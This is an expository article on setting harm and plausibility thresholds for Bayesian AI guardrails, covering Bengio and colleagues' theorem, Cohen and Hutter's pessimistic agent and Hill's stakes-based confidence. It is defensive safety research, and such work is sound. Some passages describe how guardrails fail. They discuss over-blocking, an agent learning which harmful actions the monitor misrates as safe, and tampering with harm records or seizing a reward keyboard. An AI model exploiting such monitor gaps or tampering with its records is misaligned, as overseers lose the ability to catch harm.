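# Calibrating plausibility and harm thresholds against an explicit risk budget

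## The two thresholds and the risk budget

In an AI system, a guardrail is a check that runs before an action or answer takes effect and can block it. For example, if a coding assistant proposes to delete a folder, a second program examines the proposal first. LawZero, the nonprofit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, plans a guardrail that would evaluate whether another AI's actions and responses may cause harm and block those that may.

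Guardrails are useful because nobody can test a capable system in advance on everything it might meet. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests before release are spot checks. A failed test reveals a problem, but passing every test may only mean that the testers missed the relevant case or that the system recognised the test. A guardrail checks each action in the context where it arises.

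Two thresholds determine which actions the guardrail allows. The harm threshold, C, is the estimated probability of harm above which the guardrail blocks an action. The plausibility threshold, α, is how probable an alarming hypothesis must be, given the evidence, before it can affect the guardrail's decision. Both should be based on a risk budget, r, which is the amount of harm that the people responsible for the system have declared acceptable. Calibration here means using r to set α and C.

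### Why one estimate of harm is not enough

Any estimate of harm rests on some account of how the world works, and the account may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put numbers on the problem. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, and the probability becomes

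(0.999 × 0.000000001) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The allowance for flaws was not extravagant, either. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of journal retractions that puts the rate between 0.001 and 0.01, on the assumption that every journal gets the scrutiny of the top ones. The correction matters mainly for very small estimates, and a risk of 10% would barely move.

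Often, though, several theories fit what an AI system has observed. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' harm estimates can give the wrong answer when the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate guarantees a figure at least as high as the correct member's. But it also means that the member who predicts the most harm determines every decision, however weak the evidence for that member's theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a plausibility requirement, so that a theory affects the worst case only if the evidence supports it well enough.

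A theory (or hypothesis) is a candidate account of how the world works that assigns a probability to every outcome, including harm. The true theory, which is unknown to the system, is the one that generates the data. Each theory has a prior, its probability before the evidence, and a posterior, its probability after the evidence. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability the theory gave to what the system observed. The posteriors are scaled so that they add up to 1 across all theories.

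There are two obvious ways to get a single harm estimate out of many theories. The posterior average multiplies each theory's harm probability by its posterior and adds up the products. The worst case over plausible theories is the highest harm probability among the theories that pass the α test. Bengio and colleagues run that test down a ranking from the most probable theory to the least. A theory counts if

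its posterior ≥ α × (its own posterior + the posteriors of all more probable theories).

The most probable theory always passes, and a lower α lets more theories in.

### Three theories about one deletion

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a folder of old files, and three theories about the folder fit the evidence so far.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average | Posterior ÷ running total |
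|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copies: everything in the folder also exists elsewhere | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.90 ÷ 0.90 = 1 |
| Still in use: some program reads the folder, but a backup probably works | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.08 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.082 |
| Only copy: the folder holds records that exist nowhere else | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 | 0.02 ÷ 1.00 = 0.02 |

If the three theories had equal priors, these posteriors mean that the evidence was 45 times as probable under "spare copies" as under "only copy". That is fairly strong evidence, but far from proof.

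The posterior average is 0.0009 + 0.0008 + 0.0120 = 0.0137. For the worst case, compare the last column with α. At α = 0.05, "spare copies" and "still in use" count and "only copy" does not, so the worst case is 0.01. At α = 0.01 all three count, and the worst case is 0.60. The verdicts follow:

| Rule | Estimated harm | C = 0.05 | C = 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.0137 | allow | block |
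| Worst case, α = 0.05 | 0.01 | allow | allow |
| Worst case, α = 0.01 | 0.60 | block | block |

At C = 0.012, the average blocks a deletion that the worst-case rule with α = 0.05 allows. The average includes every theory, and "only copy", with its 60% chance of harm, contributes 0.0120 of the 0.0137 average. The worst-case rule excludes that theory. If no theory is excluded, the worst case is always at least as high as the average. Once α excludes some theories, the average can exceed the worst case, but by no more than the combined posterior of the excluded theories (0.02 in this example).

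A small change in α can also change the worst case sharply. Lowering α from 0.021 to 0.02 raises it from 0.01 to 0.60, without any new evidence about the folder. The α test also depends on how finely the theories are divided. If "only copy" is split into two variants, one about customer records and one about payroll, each with a posterior of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.60, the average stays at 0.0137. At α = 0.015, however, the undivided theory counts and neither variant does, because their ratios are about 0.010.

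α may remove the true theory, in which case the worst case over the remaining theories need not bound the real risk. The failure probability, δ, accounts for this possibility. It is the chance that a guarantee itself does not hold, and Bengio and colleagues prove a theorem that relates α to δ and the true theory's prior.

### Three kinds of risk budget

C limits one action at a time, whereas a budget covers many. Suppose a guardrail releases 10,000 actions, each with a true harm probability of at most 0.012. The expected number of harmful actions is then at most 120, but it is only about 1 if nearly all of them have a probability close to 0.0001. C alone therefore does not determine r. Designers can calculate C from how bad it is to wrongly block an action relative to wrongly allowing one, or tune it on a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training.

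The budget itself comes in three forms, which are easy to confuse.

An average budget limits the expected loss, E[loss] ≤ r, where the loss measures how bad one decision was, for example 1 for an executed harmful action and 0 otherwise. The average is taken over both the next case and the random draw of the calibration set, so a developer who draws an unlucky calibration set can have a harm rate above r even though the guarantee holds.

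A high-confidence budget deals with the unlucky draw separately. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the resulting threshold has an expected loss of at most r:

P(E[loss] ≤ r) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), a review that writes the budget as β, compares the two forms and suggests that the high-confidence one may be more relevant in practice. If r = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, and 100 developers each calibrate a guardrail on their own data, an average budget would allow 50 of them to have a harm rate of 0.09 and 50 to have a rate of 0.01. Under a high-confidence budget, we should expect at least 90 of them to have a rate of 0.05 or below, but there is no limit on the harm rates of the rest.

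A whole-run budget limits the chance of harm anywhere in an episode (one complete task) or in an entire deployment. Small risks per step add up quickly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1. The episode's chance of harm is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. To keep it to 0.05, the harm probability of each action would have to stay at around 0.002.

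Dividing harm by the number of steps can hide how many tasks involve harm. An agent that leaks one file in every 20-step task has a harmful-step rate of only 0.05, even though every task includes a leak. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, call this the "control-unit mismatch" and set their budget, α, on harm per episode. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish a limit on each released prediction, also written α, from a limit on a whole deployment. They treat the deployment limit, like the definition of harm, as a normative choice, which no calibration method can supply.

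### Missed harm and overcaution

A guardrail can err by releasing an action that does harm (missed harm) or by blocking one that was acceptably safe (overcaution). If the estimates stay fixed, raising the harm threshold C increases missed harm and reduces overcaution. Lowering the plausibility threshold α has the opposite effect, because it adds theories without removing any and so can only raise the worst-case estimate.

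Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates that show the size of the trade-off in this deployed product. A fast first filter, instructed to "err on the side of blocking", stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then used step-by-step reasoning to reconsider the actions the filter had flagged. Together, the two stages stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

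That is 40 needless blocks per 10,000 harmless actions instead of 850, and 17 misses per 100 dangerous actions instead of about 7. The 17% miss rate is rough because it comes from 52 real cases. Neither stage uses a stated C or r. The instruction to err towards blocking reflects a tolerance for harm but doesn't quantify it.

As Anthropic says, whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. A guardrail that misses a sizeable share of dangerous commands can still be much better than the tired human it replaces.

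How much overcaution matters depends on what happens after a block. In auto mode, a wrong block is mostly a nuisance because the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In other systems, a wrong block can end the task. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tested filters on a planner, a program that chooses actions using a learned model of its environment. Two filters refused so many safe actions that the planner stopped before reaching most of its goals.

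That paper also proves a limit on how far thresholds alone can fix overcaution. A filter works from an internal representation of the situation, which may not distinguish some safe cases from unsafe ones. If the filter makes the same decision for all the cases it can't distinguish, it must either refuse the safe ones along with the unsafe ones or accept both. Changing C does not separate these cases, but a better representation might. In the experiment, a separately trained safety encoder led to fewer refusals and more goals reached.

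In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues try several values of α and C but leave the designer to decide how to set them together. The first open problem they list is whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. The obstacle they see is that some simple theories may class harmless actions as harmful and still remain consistent with the data, however much of it there is. A low α admits such theories. They tentatively suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent, which would give the system evidence against these theories.

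A later proposal, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also gives no values for the two thresholds. It suggests using Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain but have no goals of its own, as a guardrail. The guardrail would raise a warning if the probability of harm crosses "a specified threshold", or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The first condition is C and the second is close to α.

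## A Bayesian guardrail tested on an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues leave designers to choose α and C, but they prove how small α has to be for the worst-case rule to carry a guarantee. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst-case estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. They published the proof in 2024 and a revised version at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, together with a simulation of a slot machine that explodes when it pays out too much. The simulated world has only 1,024 candidate theories, so we can work out what a designer would give up for the guarantee there.

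### How far the true theory's posterior can fall

The true theory generates the data, so in the long run the data tend to favour it. Unlucky data can still lower its posterior probability, as when a fair coin lands heads eight times in a row and the theory that the coin is biased becomes more probable. The proof bounds how far such luck can lower the true theory's posterior.

Call that posterior p. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies p by P*(z) ÷ M(z). Here P*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and M(z) is the average probability that all the theories gave to it, weighted by their posteriors. The proof follows the inverse, W = 1/p, which rises when the true theory loses ground:

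new W = W × M(z) ÷ P*(z).

To find the expected value of the new W, weight each possible z by P*(z), because the true theory generates the data. P*(z) then cancels:

E[new W] = Σ P*(z) × W × M(z) ÷ P*(z) = W × Σ M(z) ≤ W.

The last step holds because the probabilities M(z) add up to at most 1. W can rise or fall with any single observation, but it cannot rise on average. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

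A coin flip illustrates the cancellation. Suppose two theories each have a posterior of 0.5, so W = 2. The true theory gives heads a probability of 0.5 and its rival gives heads 0.9, so M is 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. Heads would raise W to 2 × 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 2.8, and tails would lower it to 2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely under the true theory, so the expected value of W after the flip is still 2.

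An inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance of a large rise. If a supermartingale is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If the price cannot rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times what you paid is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise you could make money on average by buying the share and waiting for that price. W starts at 1 ÷ prior, so setting λ = 1 ÷ (δ × prior) gives

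P(p ever falls below δ × prior) ≤ δ.

If α is less than δ × prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, p stays above α at every step. The plausibility test compares p with α times a running total of posteriors, and that total never exceeds 1, so the true theory passes. The highest harm probability among the theories that pass is then at least as high as the true theory's.

This guarantee covers all steps and all proposed actions together, so the designer doesn't have to divide δ among them. It also doesn't require independent observations, which matters when an agent's choices determine what it sees next.

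No general proof could give a much higher lower bound on the true theory's posterior. Suppose the true theory assigns the first observation a probability of δ, a rival assigns it a probability of 1, and both make the same predictions afterwards. The observation occurs with probability δ. If it does, and the true theory's prior was small, its posterior drops to about δ times the prior and stays there, because no later evidence can distinguish the two theories.

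Without the α test, the same argument yields only a weak bound, in which the guardrail divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ × prior. With a prior of 1/1,024 and δ = 0.05, that means multiplying the product by 20,480. The result will often be above 1, and such a bound rules nothing out because a probability is at most 1.

### A simpler rule for independent observations

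If each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the true theory's posterior approaches 1, provided that the true theory has a positive prior and no other theory makes exactly the same predictions. Bengio and colleagues use this result to build a rule without α. For each action, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. In the folder example, that theory would be "only copy" and the estimate would be 0.60.

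Once the true theory is the most probable, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm, so from then on the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The theorem guarantees only that some sufficient number of observations exists. It doesn't specify the number, so there is no δ for a designer to set. The number needed depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. In the slot machine described below, suppose a rival theory's predicted payout for an arm is off by 1. Each pull of that arm typically multiplies the true theory's lead by about 1.65, so a thousandfold lead takes roughly 14 pulls. If the predictions differ by less, it takes many more. Bengio and colleagues also regard the independence assumption as unrealistic, and for safety-critical decisions they prefer the version that assumes less.

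### Ten arms and a hidden list

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine and learns from the payouts. At the start of each episode, the simulation gives each of the machine's ten arms a random list of ten features, each 0 or 1, which the agent can see. It also draws a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s. An arm's mean payout is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each payout is that mean plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each pull therefore gives the agent evidence about the hidden list, and so about the other arms. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists. The agent treats each one as a theory and starts with equal priors on all of them.

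The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a limit E, which Bengio and colleagues set to the expected mean payout of the best arm. For random lists of this length, E is about 4. An arm with a mean payout of 4 therefore explodes on about half of its pulls, an arm with a mean of 2 on about 2%, and an arm with a mean of 1 on about 0.1%.

The agent favours arms with high expected payouts, which are also the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues designed it this way to model cases where what the user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode ends after 25 pulls, after an explosion (a "death"), or when the guardrail blocks all ten arms. They ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails, each blocking an arm if the guardrail's estimate for it exceeds C.

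| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | Harm probability under the true theory | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | Average over all theories | No deaths at small C; frequent deaths at larger C, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Worst case with α | Highest harm probability among the plausible theories | α near 1: few blocks, frequent deaths. α near 0: almost everything blocked, few deaths, little reward |
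| Independent-data rule | Harm probability of the theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the worst case with a low α |

The independent-data rule has no guarantee here, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns and different hidden lists can lead to the same predictions. The cheating guardrail is a benchmark that no real system could use. Its deaths at C = 0.1 are due entirely to the threshold, since it makes no errors about harm.

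Raising α increased the reward up to a point, because agents could make riskier pulls. At C = 0.1, the trend reversed when α was high, because agents died too early to collect much.

At intermediate values of α, the worst-case guardrail behaved much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the worst-case rule performs better than the posterior average. The support for the worst-case rule comes from the theorem, which requires much smaller values of α.

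The comparison also depends on how the explosion threshold E is set. In the 2024 version, Bengio and colleagues set E to the best arm's true mean in each episode, so that arm always had a 50% chance of exploding. With that setting, the posterior average did almost as well as the cheating guardrail at larger C, with slightly more deaths and somewhat less reward. In the revised version, with E fixed in advance, the agent using the posterior average died frequently.

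In a separate run, Bengio and colleagues compared the worst-case estimate with the true harm probability while an agent pulled arms at random through 10,000 episodes, with no blocking and no deaths. At larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem requires, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms whose true harm probability was 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

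This is probably because very dangerous arms are unusual. The average arm has a mean payout of 2.5, and when α is near 1 the guardrail relies almost entirely on the single most probable theory. Early in an episode, that theory tends to predict a payout closer to average for an arm that pays 4. Whatever the cause, anyone who evaluates a guardrail by how often it overestimates harm should count the dangerous actions separately.

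### What the guarantee would cost

Each theory in the simulation has a prior of 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, which is about 0.00005. At α = 0.01, the condition would require δ to be above 10, but δ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so there is no guarantee. Even α = 0.001 is slightly too high for any guarantee.

The start of an episode shows that this is more than a loose proof. Before the first pull, all 1,024 theories have the same posterior, so the theory in nth place has 1/n of the running total. With α = 0.01, the first 100 theories pass and the other 924 fail, although only an arbitrary tie-breaking order distinguishes them. The true theory has less than a 10% chance of being among the 100. The guardrail may still overestimate the harm, because the worst of 100 theories is usually quite pessimistic, but this does not follow from the theorem.

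With α below 0.00005, all 1,024 theories pass at the start. One of them is the theory that every hidden entry is 1, under which an arm's mean payout equals its number of 1s, which averages 5. At C = 0.1 the guardrail would then allow only arms with at most two 1s. About 57% of episodes have no such arm, so they would end before the first pull. The agent gets evidence only from pulls, so the guardrail couldn't learn enough to lift the block. This fits the near-total blocking that Bengio and colleagues saw at low α, even when C was larger.

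C needs the same scrutiny. C = 0.1 limits each pull, and 25 pulls at that limit would give the 93% chance of death mentioned earlier. To turn a whole-episode budget into thresholds, a designer has to allow for two ways of failing: the true theory may drop out of the plausible set, or a permitted pull may simply turn out badly. Adding them up gives

chance of death ≤ δ + 25 × C,

whether or not the pulls are independent. A budget of 5% can be split in different ways:

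| δ | Left for permitted pulls | C | α must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.00001 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0010 | 0.000024 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.000039 |

A larger δ permits a higher α, so the guardrail takes the worst case over fewer theories, but it leaves less of the risk budget for C. With δ = 0.01 and C = 0.0016, the guardrail would at first allow only arms with at most one 1, and about 90% of episodes would end before any pull.

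Some of this loss in payout would remain even with perfect knowledge. At C = 0.1, the cheating guardrail can approve arms with a mean payout of 2, and 25 pulls of such an arm have a roughly 40% chance of causing an explosion. At C = 0.0016, it can approve only arms with a mean of 1 or 0, which lowers the chance to around 3% but halves the payout. The rest of the loss comes from not knowing which theory is true, and it grows quickly with the number of theories. Every extra binary feature halves each theory's prior. With 20 features there are about a million theories, and α would have to be below 0.00000005 for δ = 0.05.

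### An earlier rule, with a mentor

If a guardrail blocks every action, the agent needs a fallback. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) gave an agent a mentor that could act in its place, either a human or a program already known to be safe. Michael Cohen later co-wrote the guardrail paper, whose theorem about the plausible set adapts a result from his related work on imitation.

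Their agent ranks its world-models (here called theories) by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability passes a fraction β. It then looks for the plan with the best worst-case reward over that set. A higher β means more caution, as does a lower α. With the folder's three theories, β = 0.95 would keep two and β = 0.99 would keep all three.

The two rules can keep very different numbers of theories when no theory is much more probable than the others. If 1,024 theories have equal posteriors, β = 0.95 keeps 973 of them and α = 0.05 keeps 20. Both rules need extreme thresholds to guarantee that they keep a low-posterior theory. For a theory with posterior w, β must exceed 1 − w. With a prior of 1/1,024 and a 5% chance of failure, β must be above 0.99995.

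At each step the agent also decides whether to defer to the mentor. It samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

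Cohen and Hutter prove that with a high enough β the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to define the event. For any catastrophe, the set of world-models includes a copy of the true model, altered so that reward drops to zero forever once the catastrophe occurs. Until then, the two models make identical predictions, so any evidence against one counts equally against the other. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the set, any plan that causes the catastrophe has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

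The chance that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × prior of the true model),

where c is the copy's prior divided by the true model's. Suppose that the true model's prior is 1/1,024 and c is 1/1,000. To keep the chance of failure to 5%, β would have to be about 0.99999995. Events that take more computation to recognise generally have a smaller c and need a β still closer to 1. The theorem also requires the event to fall within the complexity class on which the designers built the set of models.

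Cohen, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as michaelcohen (2020), wrote in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. The agent would need more observations before it started to act, and it might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, took this to mean that an agent with a safe β may always defer.

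Taken literally, "always" contradicts the paper. Cohen and Hutter prove that for any β below 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero and the agent's performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's. But they prove both results only in the limit of infinite time. They have no finite bound on how long the agent keeps deferring, and they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction error. The agent could defer for longer than anyone would want to run it, so Shah's worry still applies in practice.

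They do show that a pessimistic agent can do more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. They also suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed. This would leave a 99% pessimistic agent room to outperform a human mentor. The argument is plausible for β = 0.99 but much less reassuring for β = 0.99999995, where the agent could exploit only patterns that are almost certain to be real.

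Their reply about small priors is more useful for the later guardrail. If the mentor acts alone for a while, the resulting posterior can serve as the new prior, and by then the true model may have a large share of the probability. Likewise, if safe demonstrations raised the true theory's probability from 1/1,024 to 0.5, the limit on α for δ = 0.05 would rise from 0.00005 to 0.025. A designer would see that some theory had reached 0.5, but not whether it was the true one. The demonstrations would also have to cover situations in which the theories disagree about harm, or they would not rule out the dangerous rivals.

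### If the true theory is missing

All these guarantees assume that the true theory is in the set and has a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and a system that gives positive priors to only two theories, one in which the probability of heads is 0.9 and one in which it is 0.1. When tails lead by three, the second theory is 729 times as probable as the first, and when heads lead by three, the reverse is true. If the tosses continue forever, the lead keeps changing sides, so the system keeps switching between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

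If heads stands for harm, a guardrail with α = 0.01 would exclude the 0.9 theory when tails lead heads by three. It would then estimate the probability of harm at 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5, and more data would not fix this error.

For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues adapt their result to cases where the true theory is absent. The theories whose predictions are closest to those of the true theory, as measured by relative entropy, can take its place, and their combined posterior approaches 1. In the coin example, however, both theories are equally close, so together they have all the probability and the harm estimate is still wrong. In general, a theory can predict ordinary observations very well and be badly mistaken about a rare harm.

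An online note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, uses the missing theory to object to the whole approach. It argues that to know the set contains an adequate theory, one would have to verify that the system's model of the world is good enough, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve.

A designer can choose a very broad set of theories without checking any of them, so the charge of circularity is too strong. Cohen and Hutter suggest the set of all world-models that a computer program can approximate in a certain technical sense, which they consider large enough to make the assumption innocuous. Bengio likewise describes the guardrail results as "assuming a sufficiently broad prior".

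But the priors must add up to 1, so a broader set leaves less probability for each theory, and α has to shrink in proportion. A common choice is to halve a theory's prior for every extra bit in its shortest description. A true theory that takes 100 bits to describe would then have a prior of around 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. Any strange theory of similar length that predicts disaster would count until the evidence ruled it out. The dilemma in the objection is therefore real, since the guarantee may not apply with a narrow set, and with a very broad one it may apply to a guardrail that blocks nearly everything and that nobody can compute.

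Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid needing one complete theory that is correct about everything. Their system would work with partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong before a risky decision. They list this as an open problem. Infra-Bayesianism, a separate research programme, also drops the assumption that some hypothesis in the set is exactly right. Its method of choosing actions resembles Cohen and Hutter's worst case, but its theorems are about different things.

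### Countable sets, faulty records and approximate posteriors

The proofs also require a countable set of theories, one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Theories with a continuously adjustable parameter break this condition. Each exact setting of the parameter usually has a prior of zero, so no positive α can be below δ times the prior. Bengio and colleagues point to known results in which the posterior concentrates near the true parameter value rather than exactly on it, but they don't derive a harm bound from them. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the set finite and so meets the condition. But the prior on any one setting of a large model's parameters would still be minuscule, and α would have to be even smaller.

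A harder problem is that the data come from records of harm, which can differ from the harm that occurs. One theory is that the system registers harm whenever harm occurs, and another is that it registers harm whenever someone records it. While the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. If the recording fails, the evidence favours the theory about records. A low α helps by keeping both theories in the plausible set until the first failure. If tampering with the records is also harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

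Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about reward. An agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward-maximiser might gain by seizing the keyboard to test which is true. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would notice that seizing it goes badly if reward depends on the operators' satisfaction. They present this argument as informal motivation, and michaelcohen adds that it probably needs a much lower β than the formal guarantee against catastrophe does.

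Finally, the theorem applies to exact posteriors, which a computer can calculate for 1,024 theories but not for a realistic set. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posteriors quickly, and searching for a cautious theory in a similar way. They warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. For the search, michaelcohen imagines an adversary that looks for a simple world-model that fits past observations and makes the agent's plan look foolish.

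Small errors matter a lot at the values of α that the theorem requires. If α is 0.00005 and the network rounds a posterior of 0.0001 down to zero, it removes a theory that should have counted, and that theory might be the true one. An agent might also learn which harmful actions the network wrongly rates as safe and then propose those. Bengio and colleagues list this danger as an open problem and have no answer yet. Their simulation could not test for it because its posteriors were exact and its agent was not trying to get past the guardrail.

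## Letting the stakes decide which hypotheses count

The slot-machine guardrail applies the same plausibility threshold to every pull. Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, argues in *Confidence and decision* (2013) that we should take more theories into account when the stakes are higher.

His example is a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory. Its fumes would damage maize if the wind carried them to a nearby farming area, so he asks meteorologists how probable that is. They disagree somewhat, but he considers "at most 10⁻⁵" (one in 100,000) fairly representative of their views, and he approves the factory. The project then falls through, and the next proposal for the same land is to grow genetically modified maize, whose pollen could reach the same farming area and cross with ordinary crops. The probability is the same because it depends on the same winds,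 but the governor thinks both the benefits and the possible harm are a thousand times larger. The same calculation would lead him to approve this project too, but he is no longer sure enough of the 10⁻⁵ estimate to rely on it.

Hill considers this reasonable. The governor is following the maxim that the more important a decision is, the more confidence a belief needs before it is used to make that decision. An investor might follow the same maxim if he buys shares in a company with a controversial new vaccine but won't let his daughter take the vaccine.

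### Two bets on one urn

Hill restates the case with an urn of one million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. His advisers, who have not counted the balls, estimate that at most ten are red. If each possible number of red balls is a theory, the advisers' estimate leaves ten theories, and what the governor knows for certain leaves 10,000.

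He considers two bets on the colour of one ball. The table gives the expected value of each bet under the worst theory in each set, assuming he values money in proportion to its amount.

| Theories that count | Small bet: win $10,000 on blue, lose $1 million on red | Large bet: win $10 million on blue, lose $1 billion on red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 red balls | +$9,989.90 | +$9,989,900 |
| 1 to 10,000 red balls | −$100 | −$100,000 |

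A worst-case rule with a fixed set of theories must treat the two bets alike, accepting both if the set has ten theories and rejecting both if it has 10,000. Hill's governor accepts the small bet, for which he trusts his advisers, but rejects the large one, for which he relies only on what he knows for certain.

The decision reverses because more theories count, and changing the harm threshold C instead would not give a principled version of this pattern. Either bet loses money on average only if the probability of red is above 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 0.0099. The large bet multiplies the small bet's gains and losses by the same factor, so the payoffs are no reason to change C.

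### How the rule works

Hill's model starts with a confidence ranking, a series of sets of probability functions (here, theories) in which each set contains the one before it. The smallest set may contain just one best estimate. A statement such as "the probability of red is at most 10⁻⁵" holds at a given level of confidence if it is true under every theory in the set for that level. Fewer statements hold across a larger set, but the decision maker can be more confident in those that do.

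In a later defence of the model, *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018), Hill compares the ranking to a scientific community. Leading scientists are at the centre, then come all full professors, then all active researchers. A claim that the whole community accepts deserves more confidence than one that only the leading scientists agree on.

A second element, the cautiousness coefficient D, assigns one of these sets to each level of stakes. Higher stakes never get a smaller set. The decision maker then evaluates each option f by its lowest expected utility over the assigned set:

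value of f = min over p in D(stakes of f) of Σ p(s) × u(f(s)).

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the probability of state s under theory p, and u(f(s)) is the utility of option f's outcome in that state. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest value. In the version Hill studies in detail, an option's stakes depend on its worst possible outcome.

Statistical confidence intervals can serve as the nested sets. In another of Hill's examples, data on a reactor component put its probability of failure between 0.0002 and 0.0005 at the 95% level, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 at the 99% level. An engineer might use the 95% interval for a smelting plant and plan for a failure probability of 0.0005. For a nuclear installation, they might insist on the 99.9% interval, which would be even wider.

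The Bayesian guardrail's posterior-based test also produces nested sets, one for each value of α, so following Hill's maxim would mean lowering α as the stakes rise. In the folder example, a guardrail with C = 0.05 might use α = 0.05 if the folder held downloads and α = 0.01 if it held medical records. On the same evidence, it would then allow deleting the downloads but block deleting the records, because the "only copy" hypothesis would count only for the records.

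In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016), Hill also allows preferences to be indeterminate when confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the stakes. Under one such rule, the decision maker prefers an option only if it is better according to every theory in the assigned set. A guardrail using this rule could ask a human when the theories disagree, instead of blocking the action.

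### An earlier reliability threshold

Much of this approach comes from Gärdenfors and Sahlin's *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982). As Paul Weirich explains in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, they start with every probability function that a person's information does not rule out and rank these functions by reliability. A function based on careful statistical testing ranks above one based on guesswork. The person sets a reliability threshold, drops the functions below it, and chooses the option with the highest minimum expected utility across the remaining functions.

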